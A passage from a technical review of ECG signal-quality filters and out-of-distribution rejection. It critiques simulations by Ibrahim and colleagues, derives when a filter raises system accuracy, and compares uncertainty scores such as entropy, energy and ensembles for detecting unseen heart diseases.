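| BUT QDB, severe | 2.221 | 1.248–2.088 | 2.313 |
| 2011 PhysioNet competition | 1.467 | 0.202–1.758 | 1.277 |

For severe noise, the best simple rule-based formula did almost as well as the diffusion model. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include any such formula in their noise test, which gave AUCs of 0.99. A formula might have caught the class 3 windows about as well and used even less energy than the small autoencoder.

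The diffusion model's advantage was much clearer with moderate noise, where its distance was nearly twice that of the best formula. No formula was reliable in every test. The index that did best on the competition data (1.758) did worst on moderate noise in BUT QDB (0.182).

The PTB-XL comparison is biased towards the diffusion model, because the researchers used that collection's noise labels to choose the model's settings. The BUT QDB results don't have this problem. The competition result is weak evidence either way, since it comes from only 138 leads.

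The method detects baseline drift poorly. The images leave out frequencies below 0.5 Hz, where most drift occurs, and no setting separated drift from clean signals by more than 0.357. Because drift distorts the level of the ST segment, an infarction classifier would need a separate check for drift or a step that removes it. The limb leads also received lower quality scores than the chest leads, so a single threshold would reject limb leads more often. The researchers suggest a different threshold for each type of lead.

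Huang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Time-Frequency Pseudo Anomalies for Multimodal Electrocardiogram Quality Assessment*, extend Deep SVDD with artificial noise. They combine several kinds of noise to imitate real disturbances, and represent each artificial anomaly both over time and by frequency. The network learns one sphere for each representation from high-quality ECGs, and the artificial anomalies help to refine the boundaries. A recording's noise score is the distance of its combined features from the centre. They report better results than other methods on several real-world datasets.

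The false anomalies could prevent hypersphere collapse, as long as the objective penalises noise that lands near the centre. Training only on high-quality signals also keeps the detector from learning to treat class 2 as normal. But the approach works only because developers know what noise looks like. They can't create false anomalies for an unfamiliar disease in the same way, and a detector tuned to noise may be no better at finding one.

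### Rejecting or cleaning signals before classification

In the diffusion study, the atrial fibrillation classifier became less accurate as the quality score fell. The researchers suggest treating signals that score below about 24 as severely degraded. In one overnight sleep recording, the score dropped below 24 after about 8.6 hours and stayed there, and a visual check confirmed that the recording no longer captured the heart's activity properly. One recording isn't enough to tell how many usable signals the same limit would discard in other patients.

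Rahman, Pal and Karmakar (2025) come closest to a working noise filter in *Impact and mitigation of blind filtering in automatic ECG analysis*. Their system detects and rejects noisy signals before the ECG analysis begins. They assessed its classification performance and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, implemented it on a smartphone. A phone has far more memory and power than a sensor patch, but a patch that relies on the phone for filtering uses energy to transmit noise.

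Accuracy on the accepted signals is not enough to judge such a system. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 windows are noisy, and the classifier is right on 90% of the clean windows and 60% of the noisy ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Filter that withholds all noisy windows | 81 | 9 | 10 |

The filter raises accuracy on the accepted windows from 87% to 90%. It prevents four wrong answers but also discards six right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the patient can record again. System accuracy, which treats every noisy window as invalid, would rise from 81% to 91%, because under this measure a right answer on a noisy window is an error and rejecting that window is a success.

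Software can also clean a noisy signal. In *Development and Validation of a Real-Time Service Model for Noise Removal*, participants wore a patch for four days of ordinary life, and medical professionals classified the arrhythmias with and without a model that removes noise. With the model, their average F1 rose from 74.5% to 91.6%. Precision improved most, from 67.9% to 92.8%, so the noise had mainly caused false reports of arrhythmia. This result may not hold for infarction, because a model that smooths the ST segment could remove the sign of disease along with the noise. Cleaning cannot recover a heart signal that is lost altogether, so a system that cleans its input still needs to reject some recordings.

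### Arrhythmias mistaken for noise

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient will die within minutes without treatment. The ECG shows a chaotic wave without QRS complexes, so even a clean recording could fit the BUT QDB definition of class 3. The database can't be used to measure how often a noise filter would mistake ventricular fibrillation for noise, because none of its participants had a diagnosed heart condition.

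In the filter studies, withholding a recording of an unfamiliar rhythm counts as a success. On a real device, the outcome depends on the message the user then sees. A message such as "Poor signal, please try again" would delay help for a patient with a dangerous rhythm.

In *Assessing ECG signal quality indices to discriminate ECGs with artefacts*, Daluwatte, Johannesen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2016) tested how well signal quality indices distinguish corrupted signals from three real arrhythmias. They used ten-second recordings from intensive care monitors that had set off an alarm for asystole (no heartbeat for four seconds), an extremely slow heart rate or an extremely fast one. Of these, 330 were high-quality signals from true alarms and 133 were corrupted signals from false alarms. An index's AUC here is the chance that it rates a corrupted signal as worse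 than a real arrhythmia.

The best index compares each heartbeat with the average heartbeat in the same window. Its AUC was 0.93 overall and between 0.93 and 0.99 for the individual arrhythmias. It works because the beats in these rhythms, however fast or slow, have much the same shape. The next best indices measure residual noise (AUC 0.87), baseline wander (0.79) and power-line interference (0.79). The residual noise and baseline wander indices worked well for slow heart rates but poorly for asystole, possibly because a signal without beats has different low-frequency content. One published rule, which rates a signal as poor if the heart rate is above 180 beats per minute, would have rejected four of the true fast rhythms.

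Daluwatte and colleagues excluded the most worrying cases, ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers) and ventricular fibrillation, because they were unsure whether the indices suit such distorted signals. The best index would probably do badly on ventricular fibrillation, since it can't be calculated when the software finds no beats. They also excluded every signal on which their two reviewers disagreed. The results for fast rhythms are based on only 7 signals from false alarms, compared with 230 from true ones.

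*A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* has a similar gap because its arrhythmia test set excludes ventricular fibrillation, ventricular flutter and paced rhythms.

*ECG signal quality during arrhythmia and its application to false alarm reduction* (2013) used far more data. The researchers graded more than 33,000 ten-second signals by hand and created another 12,000 poor-quality ones by adding noise. A classifier trained on quality indices was up to 99% accurate in normal sinus rhythm and up to 95% accurate in arrhythmias, so its lowest error rate was about five times as high for arrhythmias. Accuracy varied widely between rhythms. These figures may be optimistic because, according to *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections*, the evaluation omitted signals with brief noise.

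The 2013 study concluded that quality indices should be specific to each rhythm. This is feasible for a bedside monitor, which has already identified the suspected arrhythmia when it sounds the alarm. A filter in front of a classifier runs before the rhythm is known, so it would need either its own rough rhythm check or a single score that works for all rhythms.

Abnormalities milder than ventricular fibrillation can also be mistaken for noise. In the diffusion study, clean PTB-XL signals from patients with abnormal ECGs had lower quality scores than clean signals from people with normal ECGs. A filter based on this score would therefore reject sick patients' recordings more often, even when they are equally clean. The researchers warn that removing low-scoring signals from the training data could make the bias worse, because the model would learn mostly from healthy people.

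Software that filters out false alarms can also silence true ones. The software in *Detection of false arrhythmia alarms* (2016) decides which intensive care alarms are genuine. One version correctly dismissed 95% of the false alarms but kept only 69% of the true ones for ventricular tachycardia. Adding a new feature that describes the direction of the QRS complex raised the share of true alarms kept to 81% but lowered the share of false alarms dismissed to 69%.

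A second type of sensor could help resolve such cases. The experts who labelled the intensive care alarms as true or false could also look at the patient's pulse or blood pressure, and Daluwatte and colleagues suggest that combining several signals could separate arrhythmias from artefacts better. If a wearable device also measured the pulse optically, a steady pulse during a chaotic ECG would suggest a loose electrode. If the pulse disappeared at the same time, the device could raise an alarm instead of asking for another recording. Movement can disturb both sensors, though, so this check would be least reliable when the patient is active.

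## Simulations of the filter and classifier together

Deep SVDD separates unreadable signals from readable ones almost perfectly, but unfamiliar diseases from known ones only moderately well. These results alone don't show whether adding the filter to a classifier improves its decisions, which also depends on how accurate the classifier is and, above all, on how many recordings are invalid.

### When a filter raises system accuracy

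System accuracy counts two outcomes as correct. Either the system withholds an invalid recording, or it accepts an admissible one and gets every label right. Four numbers determine the result:

- p, the share of all recordings that are invalid
- t, the share of invalid recordings that the filter catches
- f, the share of admissible recordings that the filter falsely rejects
- a, the share of admissible recordings on which the classifier gets every label right

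If the filter's false rejections are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, then

system accuracy = p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f)·a

The first term is the correct rejections and the second is the correct diagnoses. Without a filter, t and f are both zero and system accuracy is (1 − p)·a. Adding the filter therefore changes system accuracy by p·t − (1 − p)·f·a, so the filter helps only when p·t is greater than (1 − p)·f·a.

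The table shows three cases for a classifier with a = 0.7. The values of t come from the bell-curve model used above for withheld diseases.

| Detector's AUC | False rejections (f) | Invalid caught (t) | Invalid share (p) | Without filter | With filter | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% | 29% | 35% | 45.5% | 51.1% | +5.6 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 29% | 5% | 66.5% | 61.3% | −5.2 |
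| 0.99 | 1% | 83% | 5% | 66.5% | 70.0% | +3.5 |

The first two rows describe the same filter at the same threshold. When 5% of recordings are invalid, the filter correctly rejects 15 per 1,000 but wrongly rejects 95, about 67 of which the classifier would have labelled correctly. With these error rates, the correct rejections make up for the lost correct labels only when at least 19% of recordings are invalid. For the detector with an AUC of 0.99, that share is less than 1%.

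When 5% of recordings are invalid, changing the threshold would not make the weaker detector useful. In the bell-curve model, its best threshold withholds about one recording in 10,000, which is effectively the same as having no filter.

A filter also helps less when the classifier is better, because each false rejection is more likely to discard a correct diagnosis. Raising a from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the break-even share for the weaker detector from 19% to 24%.

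If the two kinds of error are related, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the harm from false rejections. Mild noise may raise the anomaly score and also confuse the classifier. False rejections are then mostly recordings that the classifier would have mislabelled, so they do less harm than the formula predicts. They do more harm if the filter rejects unusual recordings that are easy to classify, such as one with very high voltage from a patient whose hypertrophy the classifier would have recognised.

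Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assign a loss to every outcome and prove which rule for accepting or withholding each recording has the lowest average loss. With the losses implied by system accuracy, the rule is to withhold a recording if the probability that it is invalid exceeds the probability that it is both admissible and correctly labelled by the classifier.

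Suppose a recording has a 40% chance of being invalid. If the classifier is right on 75% of similar valid recordings, the chance of a correct diagnosis is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, so the system should accept it. If the classifier is right on only half of them, the chance is 30%, and the system should reject it. An upstream filter treats both cases alike because it runs before the classifier.

In an artificial example, Franc and colleagues compared a score for detecting invalid inputs with one that also uses the classifier's risk of error. The system had to accept at least 70% of admissible inputs and at most 20% of invalid ones. The error rate on accepted admissible inputs was 15.7% with the first score and 13.3% with the second.

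### How the simulations worked

Both papers by Ibrahim and colleagues include a simulation of the complete system on PTB-XL. For each of the four withheld diseases, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a Deep SVDD filter and a classifier without any recordings of the withheld disease.
2. They added noise to about 16.5% of the recordings in the validation and test folds, including some with the withheld disease. This matched the share of unreadable windows in their BUT QDB test set.
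3. They scored every test recording with the filter and varied the rejection threshold.
4. At each threshold, they calculated the rejection rate and the system accuracy.

The classifier was a residual network (a network with shortcuts between its layers) that had done best on the PTB-XL superclasses in the benchmark by Strodthoff and colleagues. The filter used the Deep SVDD design that had best detected the same withheld disease in the earlier experiment.

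The noise came from the electrode-motion recording in the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database. To choose its strength, Ibrahim and colleagues measured the noise in the unreadable windows of BUT QDB. They estimated the underlying heart signal with a denoising method, then compared the height of its QRS complexes with the noise.

In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues made the noise more varied. Its strength varied between recordings, following the distribution they had found in BUT QDB, and it started at a random point and lasted 1 to 10 seconds. They also chose the classifier's diagnostic thresholds to maximize the share of clean validation recordings with all four labels correct. In the main comparison, the classifier had a quarter of its usual width, which suits a small device.

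As in the BUT QDB test, a single second of noise makes a recording invalid, so even a fully correct answer on it counts as an error, which lowers the score of the classifier without a filter. When hypertrophy is withheld, about 14.5% of the recordings would be admissible if noise had not been added. If the classifier labelled half of these correctly, counting those answers as correct would raise its unfiltered score by about 7 points.

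### Gains over the classifier alone

The filter raised system accuracy in every scenario. The table gives the results of the 2025 simulation, with the filter set to the threshold that produced the highest accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy a perfect filter would have achieved with the same classifier, using the invalid shares calculated below.

| Withheld disease | Classifier alone | With filter | Gain in points | Perfect filter |
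|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 50.9% | 66.3% | 15.4 | 78% |
| Conduction disturbance | 46.6% | 67.6% | 21.0 | 82% |
| ST/T change | 46.2% | 61.8% | 15.6 | 83% |
| Infarction | 46.0% | 64.1% | 18.1 | 83% |

A perfect filter gains exactly p, the share of recordings that are invalid, because it turns every error on an invalid recording into a correct rejection. Deep SVDD achieved between 43% and 60% of that gain.

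The classifier alone scores low mostly because it gets every invalid recording wrong by definition. Dividing each score by the share of admissible recordings shows that it got every label right on 69% to 74% of the admissible ones, so the value of 0.7 in the examples above is realistic for this classifier.

The 2026 simulation gave similar results, with gains of 15.0 to 19.4 points. The highest system accuracy was 65.0% for hypertrophy, 65.1% for conduction disturbance, 61.6% for ST/T change and 62.6% for infarction. Using the full-width classifier did not consistently raise these figures.

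In all four scenarios, system accuracy rose at first as the filter withheld more recordings, then peaked and fell. Under the formula, withholding an invalid recording adds one correct decision, while withholding an admissible one loses 0.7 on average. Accuracy therefore rises as long as more than about 41% of the next recordings in line are invalid. That share shrinks as the filter withholds more recordings, because it starts with the most anomalous ones.

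### Invalid recordings in each scenario

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that system accuracy depends on the proportion and type of invalid recordings. The proportion here can be calculated from the label counts published by Wagner and colleagues. Recordings with infarction count as invalid and make up 25.1% of the total. Noise makes 16.5% of the rest invalid, so about 37% of all recordings are invalid.

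| Withheld disease | Share with the disease | Invalid share including noise | Best rejection rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 12% | 27% | 22.0% |
| Conduction disturbance | 22% | 35% | 28.0% |
| ST/T change | 24% | 37% | 29.5% |
| Infarction | 25% | 37% | 35.0% |

These shares describe the whole collection, but the test used only fold 10, which has 2,198 recordings according to *Evaluator-Dependent Patient-Adaptive ECG Lead-Channel Allocation* (2026). The shares in fold 10 should be similar, because the curators balanced the folds by diagnosis. In fold 8, the share of each superclass is within one percentage point of its share in the whole collection.

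The best rejection rate was 2 to 7 points below the share of invalid recordings in every scenario, but this doesn't mean that the filter withheld the right recordings. For infarction, the published results allow a rough estimate of what it withheld. The rejection rate was 35.0%, and the gain was between 15.0 and 19.4 points. If filter and classifier errors are unrelated, only a narrow range of estimates fits both figures. The table shows these estimates for 100 recordings.

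| | Invalid | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 24–26 | 9–11 |
| Accepted | 12–14 | 51–53 |

The filter would have caught about two thirds of the invalid recordings and falsely rejected 15% to 18% of the admissible ones. Of the recordings it accepted, 37 to 39 would have had fully correct labels, compared with 43 to 48 if the classifier had run on everything. A filter can't add a correct diagnosis, so the entire gain in system accuracy comes from counting correct rejections as successes. Doctors would benefit from more reliable answers on the recordings that remain. Between 57% and 60% of those answers would be for an admissible recording with every label right, compared with 43% to 48% without the filter.

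The same threshold would lower system accuracy where invalid recordings are rare. If only 5% of recordings were invalid and the filter caught the same proportion of them, accuracy would fall by about 6 to 10 points.

*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) describes the invalid share as unknown and often unstable in practice. A wearable device, for example, probably records more unreadable signals during exercise than during sleep, so a threshold that helps during exercise could do harm during sleep.

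In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledged that the gain depends on the share of invalid recordings, but argued that their simulation was realistic because it left out only one superclass and took its noise level from real wearable recordings. They also suggested that the benefit could be larger for smartwatches, which often check for only one or two conditions, leaving more diseases unfamiliar. But the benefit depends on how many recordings show an unfamiliar disease, and that number would be kept low by the many smartwatch users who have healthy hearts.

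### How much of the gain comes from noise

A filter that rejected every noisy recording and no clean ones, regardless of disease, would gain 16.5 points in every scenario. This is more than the gains reported in 2025 for hypertrophy and ST/T change, and most of the gains for the other two diseases.

The bell-curve model estimates how much detecting unfamiliar disease adds, assuming that the filter catches all the noise, has the AUC measured in 2025 for each disease, and uses the threshold that gives the best system accuracy.

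| Withheld disease | Gain from noise | Estimated gain from disease | Estimated total | Reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 16.5 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Conduction disturbance | 16.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| ST/T change | 16.5 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| Infarction | 16.5 | 1.4 | 17.9 | 18.1 |

The estimated totals are within 2 points of the reported gains, so noise detection could account for nearly all of the improvement. The estimate doesn't prove this, because the real filter may have missed some noise and caught more disease than the model predicts. Ibrahim and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how many noisy recordings and how many clean recordings of the withheld disease the filter caught. They could also rerun the simulation without added noise, in which case the model predicts gains of only 1 to 4 points.

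The 16.5% noise level is probably high for many settings, because it partly reflects the selective grading of BUT QDB. At 4% noise, the median in the SensEcho study, the estimated gains fall to between 5 and 7 points if nothing else changes. If, in addition, only 2% of recordings showed the unfamiliar disease, the best threshold would let almost all of those recordings through, and the gain of about 4 points would come only from rejecting noise.

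### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Ibrahim and colleagues found each peak by trying every threshold on the test recordings. They write that a deployed system could not find these thresholds without labelled data, and that their accuracy figures are therefore optimistic.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of this effect for a depression questionnaire in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They used data from 44,503 people to simulate thousands of smaller studies. For each one, they picked the cutoff that worked best on its participants and measured accuracy on the same people. On average, this overstated the share of depressed people detected by 6.4 percentage points in studies with 100 participants and by 1.8 points in studies with 1,000. Fold 10 has more than 2,000 recordings, so the choice of threshold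 alone probably explains little of a 15-point gain.

The filter design was also chosen using results from the test fold, which may inflate the measured performance further. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured the effect of similar choices on image detectors by comparing detectors tuned on the kind of invalid images used in the test with detectors tuned on other kinds. Tuning a single number on the test kind overstated the AUC by 0.5 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other. Fitting a detector to all of the image features overstated it by 7.3 and 19.8 points.

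Deep SVDD trains without any invalid recordings, so it avoids the largest of these effects. But picking one design out of 100 gives more freedom than tuning one number. Lee and Kang also found no inflation when they tuned that number on a separate validation dataset, and the ECG simulations could do the same.

Fold 9 already contains the withheld disease and the added noise, so Ibrahim and colleagues could have chosen their thresholds there and tested them on fold 10. This would remove the optimism due to chance, but the thresholds would still be tuned to a disease that is supposed to be unknown. A stricter test would choose them with hypertrophy withheld and apply them with infarction withheld. The loss would probably be small, since in the bell-curve model, using the best false rejection rate for hypertrophy (2.5%) instead of the best one for infarction (7.2%) lowers the estimated gain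 for infarction by only 0.4 points. A change in the invalid share, as in the example with 5%, lowers the gain far more.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) makes the same objection to the usual practice of tuning on supplied examples of invalid data: they are often costly or impossible to collect, and the ones available may not cover the inputs a detector receives in use.

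An operator who sets the threshold with admissible recordings alone can't tell whether the filter does more good than harm, because that depends on p and t. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from admissible data is guaranteed to come close to the best rejection rule for every kind of invalid data. A method can still work well for particular kinds, such as severe noise.

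The proposed remedy is to collect unlabelled recordings from real use, which contain an unknown mixture of admissible and invalid ones. A second model is then trained to distinguish this mixture from the training data, and its output indicates which recordings are more common in use than in training. A hospital could collect the mixture by saving its first few thousand ECGs. The method would probably work poorly for a rare disease that appears only a few times in the mixture, and it might confuse differences in equipment with differences in patients.

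### Equal credit for a rejection and a diagnosis

System accuracy weights correct rejections and correct diagnoses equally, although, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, their clinical consequences differ. A correct diagnosis can lead directly to treatment, whereas a rejected recording leaves the patient without a diagnosis. The measure also weights all errors equally, so rejecting a readable recording of a healthy heart counts the same as accepting a recording of an infarction that the classifier can't recognise.

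Other weights can change whether the same filter is judged useful. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes a classifier of skin conditions that can decline to answer. It assigns a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for withholding a known condition and 0 for a correct rejection. System accuracy in effect assigns a penalty of 1 for withholding a known case.

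Let w be the cost of withholding an admissible recording and m the cost of accepting an invalid one, with a cost of 1 for wrong labels on an admissible recording. If the system withholds an admissible recording, it pays w but avoids the classifier's average error cost of 1 − a. The filter therefore helps when

p·t·m > (1 − p)·f·(w − (1 − a))

The table applies this to the detector with an AUC of 0.70, f = 0.10 and a = 0.7.

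| Scoring | w | m | Invalid share at which the filter breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| Costs from the dermatology study | 0.5 | 1 | 6% |
| Accepting an invalid recording is ten times as bad | 1 | 10 | 2% |

If missing an unfamiliar disease is far worse than repeating a test, even a weak filter may be worthwhile in a clinic with few invalid recordings. Correct rejections also take work, because somebody has to repeat or review the recording. Deducting 0.2 for each one raises the break-even share under system accuracy from 19% to 23%. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test other weights, and nobody can calculate those results from the published figures without t and f at each threshold.

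The simulation results also don't include how many patients with the withheld disease the filter missed. In the estimate for infarction, the system accepted 12 to 14 invalid recordings out of every 100. If the filter caught all of the noise, these would all be infarctions, about half of the 25 in every 100 recordings, and they would go to a classifier with no output for infarction. If the filter missed some of the noise, it would have missed fewer infarctions. Ibrahim and colleagues state that their measure does not establish an acceptable rate of missed events.

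Rejections also create extra work. At the best rejection rates in the 2026 simulation, a wearable device would reject between 1,900 and 3,000 of the 8,640 recordings it scores for each patient every day. Nobody could review that many by hand, so the device would have to discard most of them or ask for review only if the rejections continue. Discarding them is reasonable when the cause is a short burst of noise but dangerous when it is an unfamiliar disease.

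The right follow-up depends on whether noise or an unfamiliar disease caused the rejection, and an anomaly score can't distinguish the two. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers, concludes that current methods can't reliably separate a classifier's uncertainty due to a corrupted signal from its uncertainty due to an unfamiliar one.

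### Artificial noise on hospital recordings

The simulations add noise to recordings made at rest, so the noisy recordings differ from real wearable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues reused a two-channel noise recording across all 12 leads, so every lead becomes noisy at the same moment. In practice, a loose chest electrode mainly disturbs its own lead, and the other eleven remain readable. Noise in all leads should be easier to detect, so the simulations may overstate how well the filter would do with a single bad electrode.

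Many of the supposedly clean recordings contain noise. The curators of PTB-XL flagged recordings with drift, static noise, short bursts of noise or electrode problems. *DR-net-Mamba* (2026), which presents a method for removing noise from ECGs, excluded the flagged recordings, and this cut its test set by a quarter, from 2,183 to 1,639. Ibrahim and colleagues mention no such exclusion. If they kept these recordings, their simulation would count a false rejection each time the filter withheld one for its natural noise. The flags also cover mild disturbances that don't prevent a diagnosis, so it isn't clear how many of these rejections would be justified. Counting justified rejections as errors would make the filter look worse than it is, whereas the noise in all 12 leads makes it look better.

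In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues called the strength of the noise they added a possible weakness, because the true strength of noise in a badly corrupted signal is hard to measure. They expected this to have little effect on their conclusions, since every detector had an AUC of at least 0.957 for unreadable signals. But those AUCs come from BUT QDB, where noise may be easier to recognise than in the simulation's 12-lead recordings of several diseases.

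In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues recommended testing the system on wearable recordings with natural noise. That test would need a dataset with both signal quality grades and diagnoses confirmed by a cardiologist, and neither BUT QDB nor PTB-XL has both.

### Commercial interest and replication

Two of the four researchers, Ibrahim and Meijer, work for NXP Semiconductors, which makes the microcontroller and built-in accelerator used in the 2026 tests. They disclose this, and the other two declare no competing interests. A German federal ministry funded the work. NXP has a more direct interest in the energy measurements than in system accuracy, which the researchers calculated on an ordinary PC. But NXP also sells chips for small devices, so a result that favours small filters on those devices suits the company.

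Both simulations come from the same group and use the same recordings, so the 2026 results do not independently confirm those from 2025. Another group could repeat the accuracy experiment without the chip, since all three datasets are public and Ibrahim and colleagues plan to release their training and evaluation code once a journal accepts the paper.

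## Experiments that reject with the classifier's own uncertainty

The simulations compared the filter with a classifier that never rejects anything, but a developer can also reject recordings using the classifier's own probabilities. These give some indication of how reliable an answer is, and several methods turn them into a rejection score. An upstream filter is worth adding only if it leads to better decisions than these scores do, or to similar decisions with fewer resources.

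### Scores from one run of the classifier

For a yes-or-no output with probability p, the entropy

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

measures how undecided the output is. It equals 0.69 at p = 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A multilabel classifier can add up the entropies of all its labels. If the probabilities must sum to 1, developers often use the highest one instead, known as the softmax confidence, and reject recordings for which it is low.

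Softmax, the function that produces those probabilities, only compares the network's raw outputs (logits) with each other. A recording with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a softmax confidence of 0.79, and so does one with logits of 10, 8 and 8. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −ln Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. The energy is −2.2 for the first recording and −10.2 for the second. Training tends to raise the logits of familiar recordings, so a high energy is a reason to reject.

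An unfamiliar recording can still have a low energy if a few units in the network's last hidden layer have very large activations. The ReAct method caps the activations in this layer at a limit c before the network computes its logits. With c = 2, activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 9.0 become 0.8, 0.6 and 2.0. Familiar recordings should have most of their activations below the limit, so the cap should change their energy little.

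Other methods treat the hidden activations as the coordinates of a point and measure how far it lies from the training recordings. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how widely the training points spread in each direction. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. An isolation forest counts the random splits needed to separate the point from the others. Deep SVDD also scores a distance between learned features, but it learns features that bring admissible recordings together, while a classifier learns features that separate the known diagnoses.

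### Scores from repeated runs

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same recording through the network many times, with different units missing each time. A deep ensemble runs the recording through several networks that started training from different random weights. In both methods, the outputs should agree on recordings that resemble the training data, but nothing in training specifically makes them agree on other recordings.

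The mutual information measures this disagreement. For T runs and L labels, it is

u(x) = Σₗ [ h(p̄ₗ) − (1/T) Σₜ h(pₜₗ) ]

where pₜₗ is the probability of label l in run t and p̄ₗ is its average over all runs. The table shows one label and two runs.

| Case | Run 1 | Run 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
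| Opposite answers | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Same confident answer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The score measures only disagreement between runs, so it does not include uncertainty that they all share. It is also zero if every run makes the same confident prediction for an unfamiliar disease. Adding the labels' scores leaves out relations between diagnoses.

Researchers often interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. They often interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In theory, an unfamiliar disease should raise the epistemic uncertainty. But de Jong and colleagues cite evidence that the two estimates rank recordings in nearly the same order, and that high aleatoric uncertainty prevents current methods from estimating epistemic uncertainty.

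Running a classifier repeatedly multiplies the computing resources it needs, and more efficient ensembles can reduce them. *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection from Holter recordings* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on recordings from portable devices that patients wear for a day or more. Two efficient designs, the batch ensemble and the packed ensemble, did best. In a batch ensemble, all members share one set of weights, and each member adjusts them with two short lists of numbers per layer. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, four separate networks need 40,000 weights and a batch ensemble of four needs 10,800. A packed ensemble places several smaller networks side by side inside one network.

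These two designs rejected the fewest ten-second segments and had the highest detection performance on the rest. But the task was only to separate atrial fibrillation from other rhythms, so the results don't show whether ensembles that need less computation can detect an unfamiliar disease.

### Unseen infarction and hypertrophy

*Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (Vranken and colleagues, 2021), the largest ECG study of these methods, compared six of them using 526,656 recordings from three datasets. Those that model both kinds of uncertainty gave the largest benefit. The two best were a form of variational inference, in which a network learns a range of values for each weight and draws from it on every run, and an ensemble with an auxiliary output. In a simulation, accuracy rose as the system referred more of its uncertain predictions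 to a physician.

Barandas and colleagues tested how well a multilabel classifier detects unseen diseases. They gave the network trained on nine labels from Chinese recordings 2,214 PTB-XL recordings with an infarction and 1,553 with hypertrophy or an enlarged atrium. None carried any of the nine labels. The AUC measures how well each score separates these recordings from 687 Chinese test recordings. Dropout and the ensembles each used 15 runs.

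| Method | Score | Infarction | Hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Entropy of the average | **0.794** | 0.764 |
| Ensemble | Mutual information | 0.751 | **0.787** |
| Dropout | Entropy of the average | 0.767 | 0.717 |
| Dropout | Mutual information | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Single network | Entropy | 0.767 | 0.703 |
| Single network | Energy, adapted to several labels | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| Single network | Mahalanobis distance | 0.614 | 0.569 |
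| Single network | Local outlier factor | 0.502 | 0.633 |
| Single network | Isolation forest | 0.524 | 0.617 |

The three outlier detectors in the last rows did poorly, although such methods are meant to find unfamiliar data. Barandas and colleagues point out that new classes from the same kind of data often resemble the known ones, which makes them harder to detect than inputs from an entirely different source.

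The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of method. Across the same 15 dropout runs, entropy had an AUC of 0.767 for infarction and mutual information had 0.450. Entropy from a single run did as well as dropout for infarction, and its AUC was only 0.027 below that of the best ensemble score.

These AUCs are probably all too high, because every admissible recording came from China and every invalid one from Germany. A score that responded only to differences in equipment or patients would also separate the two groups. Barandas and colleagues report rejection rates that allow a rough correction. At one fixed threshold, the ensemble withheld 63.4% of the unseen infarctions, 20.7% of the Chinese test recordings and 31.7% of the German PTB-XL recordings with known labels. In the bell-curve model, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.79 against the Chinese recordings and 0.72 against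 the German ones. For hypertrophy, the AUCs are 0.81 and 0.74. This correction may be too large, since some of the German recordings with known labels also showed an unlisted disease.

### One threshold at three sources

Those rejection rates come from a test of how well a threshold transfers. Barandas and colleagues scored each recording by the variance of the probabilities across the ensemble's 15 members. They chose the threshold that rejected 15% of the ensemble's training recordings and applied it unchanged everywhere.

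| Recordings | Withheld | F1 without rejection | F1 on accepted recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, held out from training | 20.7% | 0.856 | 0.915 |
| Georgia | 38.5% | 0.736 | 0.844 |
| PTB-XL, "normal" label matched to training | 31.7% | 0.699 | 0.795 |
| Unseen infarction | 63.4% | – | – |
| Unseen hypertrophy | 66.6% | – | – |

The rejection rate exceeded 15% even on new recordings from the same source. Networks usually fit their training recordings more closely than new ones, so a threshold set on training data rejects more new recordings than planned. Setting the threshold on held-out recordings would remove this part of the error.

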